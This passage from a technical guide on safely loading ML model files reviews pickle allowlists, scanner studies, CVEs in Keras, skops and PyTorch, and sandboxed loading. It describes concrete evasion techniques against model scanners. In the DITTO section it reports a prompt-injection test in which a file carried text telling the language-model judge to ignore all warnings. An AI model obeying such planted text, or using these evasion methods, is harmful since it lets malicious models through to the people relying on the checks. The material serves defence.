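2. Otherwise, put the class on the import list only. Then analyze its subclasses and the types of its attributes.

Suppose the lender wrote its own `LoanPipeline` class, with the toy `IncomeScaler` as one attribute and a list of category names as another. PickleBall would proceed like this:

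| Class | Does it define `__reduce__`? | May import | May call | Analyze next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `LoanPipeline` | No | `LoanPipeline` | | `IncomeScaler` |
| `IncomeScaler` | Yes, it returns `build_scaler` | `build_scaler` | `build_scaler` | Nothing, since the arguments are numbers |

If the allowlist lets a file import `LoanPipeline` but not call it, the file can create an empty instance and fill it in, but can't run the constructor. The simple `find_class` dictionary can't separate importing from calling. PickleBall does this by also changing how the unpickler handles instructions that call functions or classes. Its loader identifies callables by name, so it also stops a file from changing an object's name to one on the list of allowed calls.

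When a file names a callable that isn't on the import list, PickleBall continues loading the file but replaces the callable with a *stub*, an object that records the name and raises a security error as soon as anything calls it or reads from it. This allows a model to load with leftovers from training that aren't needed for prediction, such as the training program's settings, while keeping those leftovers unusable.

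The drawback is that an error may occur during a prediction instead of at startup. Refusing the file at startup is usually better for a lender, which wants to know about a bad file before the first applicant arrives.

### The test on 336 models

Kellas and colleagues collected 252 benign models made with 16 libraries. They also used 84 malicious files, 82 of which other researchers had found on Hugging Face. They built the remaining two themselves to evade scanners. A benign model counted as a success for PickleBall if it loaded, made one prediction without an error, and gave the same result as with ordinary pickle. They ran PyTorch's loader and two scanners on the same models:

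| Tool | Malicious files caught, of 84 | Benign models accepted, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 (79.8%) |
| PyTorch's loader | 84 | 157 (62.3%) |
| ModelScan | 75 | 236 (93.7%) |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 252 (100%) |

Both allowlists stopped every attack but rejected many good models. The scanners, which look for known bad behavior, missed some attacks but rejected fewer good models. (The figure of 236 comes from the paper's results table, but according to one sentence in the text, ModelScan raised no false alarms.) Five of ModelScan's nine misses used callables that weren't on its list of dangerous ones. Three fetched more code while running, and one contained an early STOP instruction, at which the scanner stopped reading. ModelTracer, from the study by Casey and colleagues, runs the file and monitors four kinds of requests to the operating system. It doesn't monitor file reads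 or writes, so it missed attacks that only read or wrote files.

The allowlists' perfect scores have the same weakness as Fickling's. Nobody designed the 84 files to get past an allowlist, so the scores show only that PickleBall stops the attacks people have used so far.

PickleBall's advantage over PyTorch's loader comes from only four libraries. PickleBall accepted 46 of the 95 models from those four, while PyTorch's loader accepted none. Of the 157 models from the other twelve libraries, PickleBall accepted 155 and PyTorch's loader accepted all 157. The comparison is slightly unfair to PickleBall, because a model counted as a success for PyTorch's loader if it loaded, without having to make a prediction.

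The 51 benign models that PickleBall rejected failed for four reasons:

| Cause | Models | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent names | 44 | Files from two versions of YOLO, an image-recognition library, left out the first part of some module names |
| Attributes added after creation | 4 | The class definition didn't mention an object that the model used |
| A second pickle | 2 | A speech model loaded another pickle file while making a prediction |
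| An older library version | 1 | The file used a class that the current version keeps only for old files |

The largest group of rejections, covering 44 models, would be easy to fix by hand. A policy listed `yolov5.models.common.Conv`, but the file referenced the same class as `models.common.Conv`. Adding the second name to the policy would have resolved the mismatch. If those models had no other problem, PickleBall would have accepted 245 of 252, or 97%.

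The two speech models failed because PickleBall replaces Python's whole pickle module, so its restrictions also applied to the second file. This also improves security, because a loader that controls only the first file could miss a nested load like the one in joblib.

Kellas and colleagues ran the models that had loaded with stubs in place of missing callables on larger standard datasets, and all of them gave the same results as with ordinary pickle. Deriving the lists took a median of only 14 seconds per library, and the restrictions added a median of only 1.75% to the loading time. That percentage compares PickleBall with Python's slower unpickler, which is written in Python. Most programs use the faster one written in C, so the real difference would be larger.

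### What PickleBall can offer a preprocessing pipeline

The 16 libraries don't include scikit-learn, so the results don't directly cover its scalers, encoders and imputers. PickleBall will probably have difficulty with scikit-learn, because its analysis can't identify the attributes of classes written in C, and NumPy's arrays and scikit-learn's decision trees are compiled code. PyTorch has the same problem, and Kellas and colleagues filled the gap with PyTorch's own list. They also had to edit the source of five of the libraries by hand before the analysis worked.

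PickleBall's lists are also long. They permitted 767 to 1,816 imports per library, but the models used only 3 to 63. The call lists had 61 to 64 entries, of which the models used 2 to 11. Some of the extra entries are necessary because a list derived from source code has to cover every model of that class, including ones nobody has saved yet.

A traced list is the better choice for a pipeline that the lender fits itself, because the lender knows exactly which artifacts it will load and the list has nine names. For a company that accepts models from hundreds of outside publishers, a derived list is more practical because reviewing a trace of each model would take too long.

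## How allowlists and model scanners fail

The lender's restricted loader accepts only nine callables, but a malicious file can sometimes get past a loader like this one. There are five ways this can happen:

- A callable on the list is dangerous by itself.
- Several harmless callables on the list do damage in combination.
- The loader checks one name and uses another.
- The loader skips the check for files in an older format.
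- The code that reads the file has a bug.

A model scanner might catch an attack that the loader misses, but scanners also fail, sometimes for the same reasons.

### Security promises in five frameworks and five hubs

Much of the evidence about allowlists comes from Digregorio and colleagues. They looked for security claims in the official documentation of five widely used frameworks (TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five model-sharing hubs.

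Most of the safer options, such as ONNX and PyTorch's `weights_only` setting, limit what a file can hold. Only Keras, with its *safe mode* setting, and skops were advertised as both restoring a complete, flexible model and protecting the person loading it.

Among the hubs, only Hugging Face documented that it scans uploads. Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub mentioned no scans, and PyTorch Hub downloads a repository and runs its Python code without any check.

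The researchers then studied the source code of Keras and skops. Both store a model's structure as JSON, yet the researchers found six ways to run code during loading:

| Tool | What went wrong | Fix | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | A file could present almost any Python function as a layer of the model | Version 3.9 accepts only trusted modules, mostly Keras's own | CVE-2025-1550 |
| Keras | A file could use Keras's own functions to switch safe mode off | Keras checks the type of each object and blocks several functions | CVE-2025-8747, CVE-2025-9906 |
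| Keras | Safe mode had no effect on files in the older HDF5 format | Version 3.11.3 applies it to them too | CVE-2025-9905 |
| skops | The check ignored the field that says which attribute to fetch | Version 0.12.0 checks it | CVE-2025-54413 |
| skops | The check read a module name that the loader ignored | Version 0.12.0 accepts only the real module name | CVE-2025-54412 |
| skops | A documentation tool opened some files with joblib | Version 0.13.0 asks for explicit permission | CVE-2025-54886 |

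Before this work, the public register of vulnerabilities had no entry for Keras's safe mode or its current file format, and only one for skops. The low count probably reflected how few people had looked for vulnerabilities more than how safe the tools were.

### Dangerous callables and dangerous combinations

Python's `getattr` can fetch a dangerous function, so it doesn't belong on an allowlist, but it is hard to exclude because some legitimate models use it. *DITTO* examined 21 files that Hugging Face had labeled unsafe and found no attack in any of them. Most were image-recognition models that use `getattr` to fetch a method of one of their own parts. To load such a model with a restricted loader, someone has to either permit `getattr`, which is easier, or write a narrower replacement.

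Such mistakes seem to be common. *Pain Pickle* (Huang and colleagues, 2022) found insecure custom loaders in 25% of the projects it studied, according to Applegate and Kellas.

The first two Keras flaws show how a sensible fix can still leave a gap. At first, Keras did little to check which functions a file could name. Version 3.9 added an allowlist that consisted mainly of Keras's own modules, which seemed harmless because they contain the code for building models. But they also contain a function that changes Keras's settings, including safe mode, and the function that loads a model. A file could use the first to turn off safe mode and the second to load another model without protection, even though both functions worked as intended.

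The mistake was to permit whole modules. The lender's list instead permits nine callables by exact name, none of which changes a setting or loads a file. A short list is also easier to check for dangerous combinations. Nine callables form 81 ordered pairs, which a reviewer could consider in an afternoon, while 60 form 3,600. *DITTO* reports no known attack that combines callables permitted by PyTorch's default list, though researchers have built such attacks against other lists.

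### When the check and the loader read different fields

A skops file describes each object in several fields, such as its module, its class and the kind of step needed to rebuild it. skops uses these fields first to tell the user which types the file contains and then to load the objects. Two of the flaws arose because the two stages used different fields.

In one case, the step calls a function from Python's `operator` module, which contains functions for operations such as addition. Suppose a file gave the module as `sklearn.linear_model` and the class as `add`:

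| | What skops used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check | Module and class | The user sees `sklearn.linear_model.add` |
| Loader | Class only | Python runs `operator.add` |

The `operator` module includes harmless functions such as addition, but also functions that can run other code. A user could therefore approve an attack that looked like part of scikit-learn. Since version 0.12.0, skops has rejected the file unless its module field is `operator`.

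The other case concerns a step that fetches an attribute of an object. The check covered the module and class named in the file, but the loader used a third field, the attribute's name. An attacker could chain several such steps in a file to get from a permitted scikit-learn object to Python's most powerful built-in functions. The user might see only `builtins.int`, the type for whole numbers. Version 0.12.0 compares the stated class with the actual object and also shows the user the attribute's name.

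A careful reviewer couldn't have prevented either attack, because the information on the screen was false. A fixed list in a deployment script wouldn't have been reliable either. In the attribute case, the loader never used the stated type, so an attacker who knew the list could have stated a type that was on it.

The lender's `ListedUnpickler` doesn't have this particular gap, because its check and its lookup use the same two values.

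### Old formats and silent fallbacks

Keras can still load models in HDF5, its previous format. When a user loaded such a file with safe mode on, Keras ignored the setting without warning. An attacker could simply put arbitrary Python code in a *Lambda layer*, a layer that holds a custom function.

Google's security team declined to treat this as a vulnerability. It told the researchers that it no longer considered safe mode reliable enough to be a security boundary, and that "models are code". The Keras developers disagreed and extended safe mode to the old format.

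The skops fallback was in a tool that writes *model cards*, documents that describe a model. The tool first loads the model. If the file was a ZIP archive, as genuine skops files are, the tool used the skops loader with all its checks. Otherwise it switched to joblib without telling the user. Because the tool chose the loader by the file's contents, not its name, an ordinary malicious pickle called `model.skops` would run its code. Since version 0.13.0, the tool has refused to use joblib unless the user sets `allow_pickle`.

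The lender's production server doesn't need to write model cards, but its build system might write them for every release. The build system can also request signatures, so code that ran there could do more damage than on one server. The team should therefore look for every program that opens the artifacts, including those that only produce documentation or reports.

### Bugs in PyTorch's restricted loader

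PyTorch's documentation presented the `weights_only` setting as the safe way to load a model. OSV's *PyTorch*, a copy of the official security advisory in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, reports that a file could run code even with this setting on (CVE-2025-32434). According to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), the flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it.

Every version in which a cautious user had to choose the setting, before it became the default, therefore had the flaw.

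A second flaw became public in January 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) reports that in PyTorch versions before 2.10.0, a malicious file could corrupt the program's memory despite `weights_only`, and potentially run code. An allowlist gives little protection against memory corruption because it controls only which Python callables a file may name, and an attacker who can overwrite the program's memory may not need to name a forbidden one. As of 30 January 2026, the record listed no known real attacks that used the flaw.

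Security fixes protect only the people who install them. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as vulnerable. One package is version 2.6.0, which has the fix for the first flaw but not the second. Digregorio and colleagues counted Keras downloads in the three weeks after version 3.9.0 came out with its security fix. That version was the most downloaded, but the next two, both from 2023, together had about 2 million downloads.

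Watching for security announcements isn't enough either. In January 2025, the Keras developers fixed another unsafe way of loading weights but didn't publish an advisory. Somebody had reported the problem to a bug-bounty site almost a year earlier. The lender should update its loading libraries on a regular schedule and run its allowlist tests each time.

### How a setting called "safe" affects users

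Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people who work with machine learning. Participants saw four short scripts that load a shared model and rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would feel running each. Two used Keras and differed only in whether safe mode was on. The other two used PyTorch with `weights_only` on or off. The researchers didn't tell participants that the survey was about security. They received 62 responses and analyzed the 53 from people who had loaded or shared models before.

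| Setting | Average comfort, off | Average comfort, on | Worried about code execution, off | Worried about code execution, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras safe mode | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 people | 8 people |
| PyTorch `weights_only` | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 people | 13 people |

Both settings block many attacks, so some increase in comfort is reasonable. But with safe mode on, 45 of the 53 participants reported no worry about code execution, although the researchers had found three ways to bypass the mode. Four of the survey's nine security specialists were still worried, compared with four of the other 44 participants.

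The effect may be smaller for PyTorch because the name "weights only" describes what a file contains, while "safe" implies that loading it is safe. It may also be smaller because `weights_only` requires extra work from users, who have to supply the model's code themselves. The survey data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

The 53 participants also don't represent practitioners in general, because the researchers found them through social media and their own contacts. A statistical test showed that the difference for Keras was very unlikely to be chance, but such a test can't correct for who took part. Participants might have guessed what the researchers expected when they saw two scripts that differed in a single word, and the comfort they reported may not match what they do at work.

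In the same survey, 39 of the 53 said they would feel more comfortable with a model from a hub that scans its files, such as Hugging Face.

### Two malicious files with the label "Safe"

To test whether that comfort was justified, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded files that exploited the six flaws they had found to Hugging Face, with the company's permission. The flaws had been public for several weeks, and the researchers did not disguise the files. For comparison, they also uploaded Keras models with a harmless Lambda layer, a malicious one or no Lambda layer.

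Hugging Face used four scanners. PickleScan looks for suspicious imports in pickle files, ClamAV is a general antivirus program, and Protect AI and JFrog supply scanners made for models. The final label was the most severe of the four results.

| Uploaded file | Scanners that raised an alarm | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, function presented as a layer | Protect AI | Unsafe |
| Keras, safe mode switched off | Protect AI | None, because JFrog's scan never finished |
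| Keras, malicious layer in the old format | JFrog | Unsafe |
| skops, unchecked attribute | None | **Safe** |
| skops, ignored module name | None | **Safe** |
| Malicious pickle named as a skops file | Protect AI, JFrog | Unsafe |
| Keras, malicious layer in the current format | JFrog | Unsafe |
| Keras, harmless Lambda layer | Protect AI, JFrog | Unsafe |
| Keras, no Lambda layer | None | Safe |

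No scanner supported the skops format. Protect AI reported "No issue" and JFrog "not a model", and Hugging Face combined these into "Safe", which a user would reasonably have taken to mean that a scanner had examined the file.

PickleScan missed the disguised pickle because it relied on the file's extension. It flagged the file as a malicious pickle when the researchers uploaded it as `.pkl`, but reported "not a pickle" when the extension was `.skops`, `.json` or `.keras`.

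The harmless Lambda layer produced false positives. Protect AI's rule flags any Lambda layer, whatever it does, and JFrog described this one as malicious. Users who see many such warnings may stop reading them.

Hugging Face may have improved its scanners since. A team can test any scanner in a few minutes by giving it harmless files that call an unlisted function, such as one that prints a line, in every format and with every extension the team uses. If the scanner reports no problem with one of these files, the team can't rely on a clean result for that format.

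### When a scanner and Python disagree about a file

A scanner has to predict what Python will do with a file. Most pickle scanners read the file with Python's `pickletools` module. The server loads it with one of two other implementations, a fast one in C or a slower one in Python. Applegate and Kellas tested whether all three handle pickles the same way. Their program generated short random pickles, ran each one through the three implementations in Python 3.13.0, and recorded which raised an error. For the two that load files, it also compared what they stored in memory.

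The program found 14 differences, each within ten minutes of starting a run. A researcher who spent 60 hours reading the source code also found 14. Ten were the same, so each method missed at least four.

Four of the differences the program found mattered for security, because `pickletools` stopped with an error on files that Python could load. In one, `pickletools` accepted only decimal numbers where the other two also accepted hexadecimal ones. A malicious file that exploited this difference made PickleScan report an error and then print a summary with zero infected files. Python's developers had fixed three of the four differences by the time the paper appeared.

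The summary also showed that PickleScan had scanned zero files. A release script that checks only the number of infected files would let the attack through. The script should also stop on any error and confirm that the number of scanned files matches the number it submitted.

Attackers can also hide the pickle from the scanner. According to *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026), Liu, Meng and colleagues built more than 20 malicious models that none of the common pickle scanners classified correctly (*The Art of Hide and Seek*, 2025).

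A restricted loader checks each name when Python is about to use it, in the same pass that builds the object, so it doesn't have to predict which names the file will use. If the file is malformed, the load fails and the server doesn't start. This is the main reason to rely on an allowlist instead of a scanner, even though both can have bugs.

### Scanners that learn from examples

The older scanners classify a file by the callables it references. ModelScan uses a *denylist*, a list of callables known to be dangerous, so it misses dangerous callables that nobody has added. Fickling uses an allowlist and flags any callable not on it. PickleScan uses both.

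SafePickle, a tool by Ohayon and colleagues, calculates what percentage of a pickle's instructions belong to each type and ignores the names in the file. A classifier learns which mixtures of instructions are typical of malicious files. The researchers collected 727 files from Hugging Face and labeled 648 as benign and 79 as malicious by translating each pickle into Python code and reading it. They published the files but not the tool.

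On part of this collection, their best classifier caught 87.5% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 3% of the benign files. They report an F1 score of 90%, compared with 7% to 63% for existing scanners, but these scores aren't comparable. (F1 combines the share of attacks that a tool catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.) The scanners' scores cover only attacks, while the 90% appears to be the average of one score for detecting attacks and another for recognizing benign files. The published rates fit a test with 16 malicious and 130 benign files, in which the classifier caught 14 attacks and raised four false alarms. That gives an F1 of 82% for detecting attacks.

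The classifier did worse on files from other sources. On the models that Kellas and colleagues had collected for PickleBall, it caught 93% of the attacks but wrongly flagged 39% of the benign files. PickleScan caught 97% and wrongly flagged 7%. Ohayon and colleagues report an F1 of 81% for their classifier in this test, but its detection and false-positive rates give about 59%.

Another obvious way to attack a tool that looks only at percentages is to pad the file with harmless instructions. If a malicious pickle has 20 instructions and one of them is REDUCE, which calls a function, REDUCE makes up 5% of the instructions. Adding 980 harmless instructions lowers its share to 0.1%. The researchers leave tests against such manipulation to future work.

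SafePickle did have one clear success, catching all nine files that the researchers had rebuilt from *The Art of Hide and Seek*. The existing scanners couldn't read most of these files.

The researchers' collection includes a joblib file from Hugging Face that runs a system command when loaded, even though the callables it appears to import are typical of a scikit-learn model. All of Hugging Face's scanners except ClamAV had labeled it safe. A second pickle inside the file, like the ones joblib creates for object arrays, could explain why.

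### Judging a callable by how the file uses it

*DITTO* tries to solve the `getattr` problem by examining what a file does with each callable. It works in four steps:

1. It starts the framework's normal loader, so it finds the same pickle data that a real load would, and takes over before Python runs any of the instructions.
2. It follows the instructions but doesn't run any callable outside PyTorch's default allowlist. Instead, it records what the file would have called and with which arguments.
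3. It discards the steps that have nothing to do with those callables, which shortens the record by 89% on average.
4. A language model reads the rest and decides whether it looks like the normal rebuilding of a model or like an attack.

The first step prevents attackers from hiding a pickle in a package that only the framework can open. The second also helps against a trick that the researchers discovered. Pickle can import a callable by its number in a table that Python keeps in memory, and a file can change the table before using the number. ModelScan missed both of the researchers' test files that used this trick. The lender's loader would refuse them, because changing the table requires importing part of Python's `copyreg` module, which isn't on the list.

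The researchers tested *DITTO* and three older scanners on 959 benign and 92 malicious files. The published error rates leave out files that a scanner couldn't read. In the table below, the number of attacks that got through includes those files, worked out from the published rates:

| Scanner | Files it couldn't read | Attacks missed or not read, of 92 | Benign files wrongly flagged | Seconds per file |
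|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 20.7% | 16 | 4.9% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 1.7% | 7 | 28.7% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 1.1% | 10 | 99.5% | 0.25 |
| *DITTO* | 0% | 0 | 0.7% | 4.21 |

*DITTO* assembled this collection itself, and some of it was bound to favor the paper's own tool. Nine of the 92 attacks, including two from *DITTO*, came from work on evading scanners. The collection also included the 21 harmless files that Hugging Face had labeled unsafe. But these choices explain only a small part of the difference in false alarms, since PickleScan wrongly flagged more than 270 files.

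The language model is the less predictable part. With the default model, *DITTO* detected all 92 attacks in each of three runs. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24, mostly harmless demonstrations. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. In seven of the default model's 20 false alarms across the three runs, the output described normal behavior but labeled the file malicious.

An attacker could also write text into a file to influence the language model. *DITTO* was tested against this once, with a note telling the model to ignore all warnings, and still detected the attack. One test is little evidence that it would detect attacks by someone who can keep trying different wordings.

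### Why published error rates differ so much

The same scanner can look excellent in one study and useless in another. These are the shares of benign files that three scanners wrongly flagged in different tests:

| Scanner | Kellas and colleagues, PickleBall's files | Ohayon and colleagues, PickleBall's files | Ohayon and colleagues, own files | *DITTO*, own files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 6% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
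| PickleScan | Not tested | 7% | 100% | 29% |
| Fickling | Not tested | 43% | 14% | 99.5% |

The first two columns use nearly the same files, yet ModelScan's result is 6% in the first and 100% in the second. The difference probably comes from how the researchers ran the scanner or interpreted its output. Ohayon and colleagues, for instance, counted a file as malicious if ModelScan reported any issue.

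Fickling's false-alarm rate varies even more between tests. In Trail of Bits' own test, it wrongly flagged only 1% of clean files. *DITTO* says that Fickling's default list permits only a few built-in types such as `set` and `bool`, so almost any real model triggers an alarm. Trail of Bits tested a longer list made for machine-learning files.

In most of these studies, the people who built the tool also chose the test files and configured the competing tools, so a team considering a scanner should run it on about 50 of its own files, with the settings it plans to use, and count the alarms.

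### What scanners are good for

The argument for scanners is that most attackers reuse simple techniques that scanners have recognized for years, rather than the latest research, and a scan takes very little time. *DITTO*'s results support this. Excluding the nine attacks from evasion research leaves 83, nearly all of which other researchers had found on Hugging Face. PickleScan caught all 83, taking a fifth of a second per file. These attacks were already public, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would catch new ones, but an old attack can still take over a server that loads it.

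Digregorio and colleagues conclude that teams should treat scanners only as a first line of defense. A pipeline should therefore stop a file if the scanner raises an alarm, hits an error, doesn't finish or doesn't support the format. A file that raises no alarm should still have to pass every other check before the pipeline accepts it.

The best place for a scanner is where outside files enter the company, before anyone opens or converts them. If the lender brings in 40 outside pickle files a year, PickleScan would raise about 11 false alarms at the rate in *DITTO*'s test, and an engineer could look into each one. A hub that receives 10,000 such files a day would get almost 2,900 false alarms a day and would need a more precise tool to recheck the flagged files. *DITTO* could do this, but it should run on an isolated machine because it starts the framework's own loader on an untrusted file.

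A scanner adds less for artifacts that the lender makes itself, because the restricted loader already blocks most planted code and no scanner in these studies would detect an altered mean. A scan before signing takes a fifth of a second and is still worthwhile. If someone has taken over the training job and added code to the scaler, an alarm from the scan stops the release before it is signed.

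## Loading a release safely and testing the checks

A scan before signing is the last check before the release goes to the artifact store. The server that receives the release has to verify the signature before it loads the scaler, because loading the file runs any code in it.

### The loading routine in order

```
load_release(store, policy):
    make a private folder that only the loader can write to
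    fetch the statement, signature and manifest, up to a fixed size

    check the signature with a public key that the policy approves
    check the name, environment, version and expiry against the policy
    check that the manifest matches the signed root digest and version
    check that the policy permits every file name and format listed
    check that the release contains exactly the listed files

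    for each listed file:
        fetch it, stopping if it exceeds its listed size
        read it once, and check its size and digest

    rebuild the steps from the checked bytes
        (for a pickle: in an isolated process, with the class allowlist)
    run the known inputs and compare the results
    record the version, root digest and result
    switch to the new release

if any step fails:
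    record the step and the reason
    discard the new files and keep the current release
```

Every step relies only on data that an earlier step has checked or limited. The size limit comes first because the server can't yet trust anything it downloads. The signature covers the short statement, the statement contains the manifest's digest, and the manifest gives the size and digest of every file. Android's system updater works in much the same order, verifying the signed description of an update and then checking the rest mostly with SHA-256 digests.

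The policy check comes before file hashing because it is faster. Rejecting an expired release takes microseconds, while hashing an 8 GB model takes about eight seconds. As CoSAI notes, a policy can also forbid whole formats, such as pickle.

The server deserializes nothing until it has verified the signature and all the digests, because loading a pickle runs the instructions in it. The same rule makes sense for JSON and safetensors, because their parsers can have bugs and a file that matches a signed digest at least went through the lender's own release job.

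Every file in a release needs to be checked, not only the most important one. *BadEngram (2026)* describes a backdoor in language models that store extra knowledge in a memory table. The attack alters the weights that connect the table to the rest of the model, so the table's hash still matches. The paper's verifier, which compares every file with a signed manifest, accepted the genuine model and rejected the altered one.

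The test with known inputs comes last because it needs working preprocessing steps. By then any planted code has already run, so the test can find wrong values but can't protect the server from an attack.

### When a file changes between the check and the load

The earlier `check_release` function hashes the files in a folder. If the server then opens `preprocessing.json` by name, it reads the file a second time, and an attacker may have replaced it in between. This is a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw. *Atomicity for Agents (2026)* explains that a path is not a stable reference to one file. Anyone who can rename files or create links in the folder can make the path lead to a different file.

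If the server hashes the scaler first and then spends eight seconds hashing the 8 GB model, an attacker can replace the scaler during that time. Even a very short gap between checking a file and loading it can be enough. Naeem and Henry (2026) measured a similar gap in runc, a program that starts containers, in *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU*. The median gap was at most 28 microseconds, yet the attack succeeded in 603 of 2,000 runs.

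The simplest remedy is to read the file once, then hash and load the same bytes:

```python
import hashlib

def read_checked(path, size, sha256):
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        data = f.read(size + 1)
    if len(data) != size or hashlib.sha256(data).hexdigest() != sha256:
        raise ValueError(f"{path} does not match the manifest")
    return data
```

The server can pass the result to `json.loads` or to `ListedUnpickler`, which already accepts bytes. The earlier `load_preprocessing` function opens a path, so the lender should change it to accept bytes too.

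This works well for a 40 KB scaler. For the 8 GB model, the server may briefly need 16 GB of memory, for the file's bytes and the model it builds from them, and some libraries accept only a path. There are two other remedies:

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One read into memory | Any later change on disk affecting the load | Someone who controls the loading process can change its memory | Preprocessing artifacts |
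| Read-only storage | Changes by programs on the server | Whoever manages the storage can still change the file | Large models |
| Content-addressed storage, where each file's name is its digest | A new version replacing an old one under the same name | Someone with write access can put different bytes under the old name | Sharing files between releases |

Content-addressed storage therefore still needs a digest check at every load, unless the storage system itself prevents overwriting.

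A program can also open a file once and keep it open while it hashes and loads it. This stops an attacker from swapping in another file by renaming it, but not from writing into the open file. Memory mapping, which joblib and other libraries use to avoid copying large arrays, has the same weakness. The program reads parts of the file only when it needs them, so a change made after the check can still reach the model.

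The lender can read its preprocessing artifacts into memory and put the model on a volume that only the deployment system can write to. The server can then check the model there without its own programs being able to alter it. CoSAI recommends verifying a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it. If the lender can do only one of these checks, the second is better because it also detects changes made while the file was on disk.

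### Loading in an isolated process

A restricted loader can have bugs, so the lender should load any remaining pickles in a separate process that has little an attacker could use. The process should have no network connection, no passwords and no permission to write to the release or to other programs' files. It should also have limits on memory, running time and the number of processes it can start.

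The isolated process should start as a new program. If Linux instead creates it by copying the server process (*forking*), it begins with a copy of the server's memory, which may include database passwords. A new program can still inherit passwords through environment variables, so the server should clear those variables before starting it.

Containers and virtual machines can provide this isolation, but they take time to start and someone has to maintain their disk images. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a lighter tool for Linux that restricts a process's access to files, the network, other processes and the operating system's functions, without needing administrator rights. It adds about 5 milliseconds to startup, which is negligible for a process that starts once and then runs for days.

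The isolation fails if the server trusts what the process sends back. Python's `multiprocessing` module makes this mistake easy because it uses pickle for all communication between processes, as Python developer Davin Potts explains in a 2016 bug report about the module's queues. If the isolated process loads a malicious scaler and returns a Python object through a queue, the server unpickles data that the attacker controls, outside the sandbox and without an allowlist. In a 2020 report about running code this way, Karthikeyan Singaravelan quotes the documentation's warning that the receiving function unpickles data automatically.

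The isolated process should therefore keep the rebuilt scaler and do the preprocessing itself. The server sends it applicants' records as JSON and receives lists of numbers, also as JSON. Before using the numbers, the server limits the length of the reply and checks that it has the right number of rows and columns and no infinite or missing values. The server should never accept a pickled object, a path to open, a class to import or a command to run.

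Loading a pickle once in isolation without incident doesn't show that it is safe to load normally on the server, because the code may detect the test environment and do nothing there. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution (2026)*, which examined five model-sharing platforms, reports that most of the malicious code it found was of a kind that looks for signs of a virtual machine.

### Monitoring a model while it loads and runs

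*Dynamic analysis* runs a model in isolation and records what it does to the computer. Two systems from 2026 cover both loading and *inference*, when the model makes predictions.

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, start from the idea that ordinary software does many different things, while models in the same framework behave much alike. Loading a PyTorch model from a local file, for example, shouldn't require a connection to a remote server. Their design, MOAT, has four parts:

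1. An *action abstraction* translates requests to the operating system into actions such as "read this file" or "start a process".
2. *Execution boundaries* list the actions the researchers expect from each framework in each phase.
3. An *orchestrator* imports the libraries and finishes other preparations, then marks the start and end of the phase.
4. A *tracer* compares every action during the phase with the list and reports anything else.

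The researchers built the lists by running 600 harmless models they generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, then reviewing each new action by hand. Each list has only 4 to 21 entries. They estimate that an experienced analyst could add another framework in one or two working days.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* presents ModelShield, a tool that takes the opposite approach by looking for 195 known patterns of harmful behavior, such as reading a private key and then sending a similar amount of data over the network. It also tracks which model operation caused each request, even when the model starts new processes.

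Both groups tested their tools on PickleBall's collection and on models from public hubs:

| | RE-MOAT, the working version of MOAT | ModelShield |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an alarm | Any unexpected action | A known harmful pattern |
| Hub models analyzed | 77,974, loading only | 145,000, loading and inference |
| Malicious models found | 23 | 41 |
| False alarms on PickleBall's benign models | 0 | 0 |
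| Attacks missed in PickleBall's collection | 21 of 80 | 37 of 84 |
| Time | Up to about 2.3 seconds of setup and 3.2 of tracing, on average | 12.3 seconds per model, median |

Digregorio and colleagues report no missed attacks because they relabeled those 21 files as benign. Eighteen of them only print a message or do something similar, and the other three fail or never run the code they contain. ModelShield's misses include 16 files that only print and four that write files to harmless locations. RE-MOAT caught the ones that write files, which shows an advantage of listing expected actions instead of harmful ones.

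Whether printing counts as an attack depends on the user. For a hub that screens millions of models, a printed greeting is a low priority. But a lender's own scaler should never print anything, so a message would mean someone had added code to it. The restricted loader would block such a file anyway, because `print` and `eval` aren't on its allowlist.

The results from public hubs give little evidence of how many attacks the tools missed. Digregorio and colleagues manually checked only the 23 models that RE-MOAT flagged. They also left out 10,815 files that needed extra libraries, about 12% of the total. ModelShield's researchers did a better check by running four other scanners on 10,000 models. Those scanners flagged 565 models, of which eight were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of the eight.

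RE-MOAT detected all 31 test attacks, none of which it had seen before, including four that used a Keras flaw that was not yet public. These attacks were conspicuous (for example, sending a private key to another computer), so the result may not apply to quieter ones. The tool also has no defenses against code that detects monitoring. Digregorio and colleagues say they know of no model files that contain such code, though the virtual-machine checks in the study of five platforms suggest that attackers have at least considered it.

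ModelShield found 41 malicious models, 19 of which acted only during inference. A test that only loads a file would have missed those 19, which is another reason for the lender to run its known inputs inside the isolated process.

RE-MOAT doesn't support scikit-learn, but the lender can apply its idea more simply. Once the isolated process has imported its libraries and received the checked bytes, the sandbox can block it from opening any more files, connecting to a network or starting a program, since rebuilding a scaler shouldn't require any of these.

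Neither system would detect an altered mean, because subtracting 0.50 instead of 0.30 requires exactly the same help from the operating system.

### A known-answer test on five rows

To find altered values, the server can process a few made-up applicants and compare the results with answers calculated in advance. This test uses the lender's two-input model, which computes *z*(income) − 1.5 × *z*(debt ratio), with means of 50,000 and 0.30 and standard deviations of 20,000 and 0.10. The last two columns show the scores after the two earlier attacks, one on the scaler's debt mean and one on the value the imputer fills in for a missing debt ratio:

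| Applicant | Income | Debt ratio | Expected score | Debt mean changed from 0.30 to 0.50 | Fill value changed from 0.30 to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
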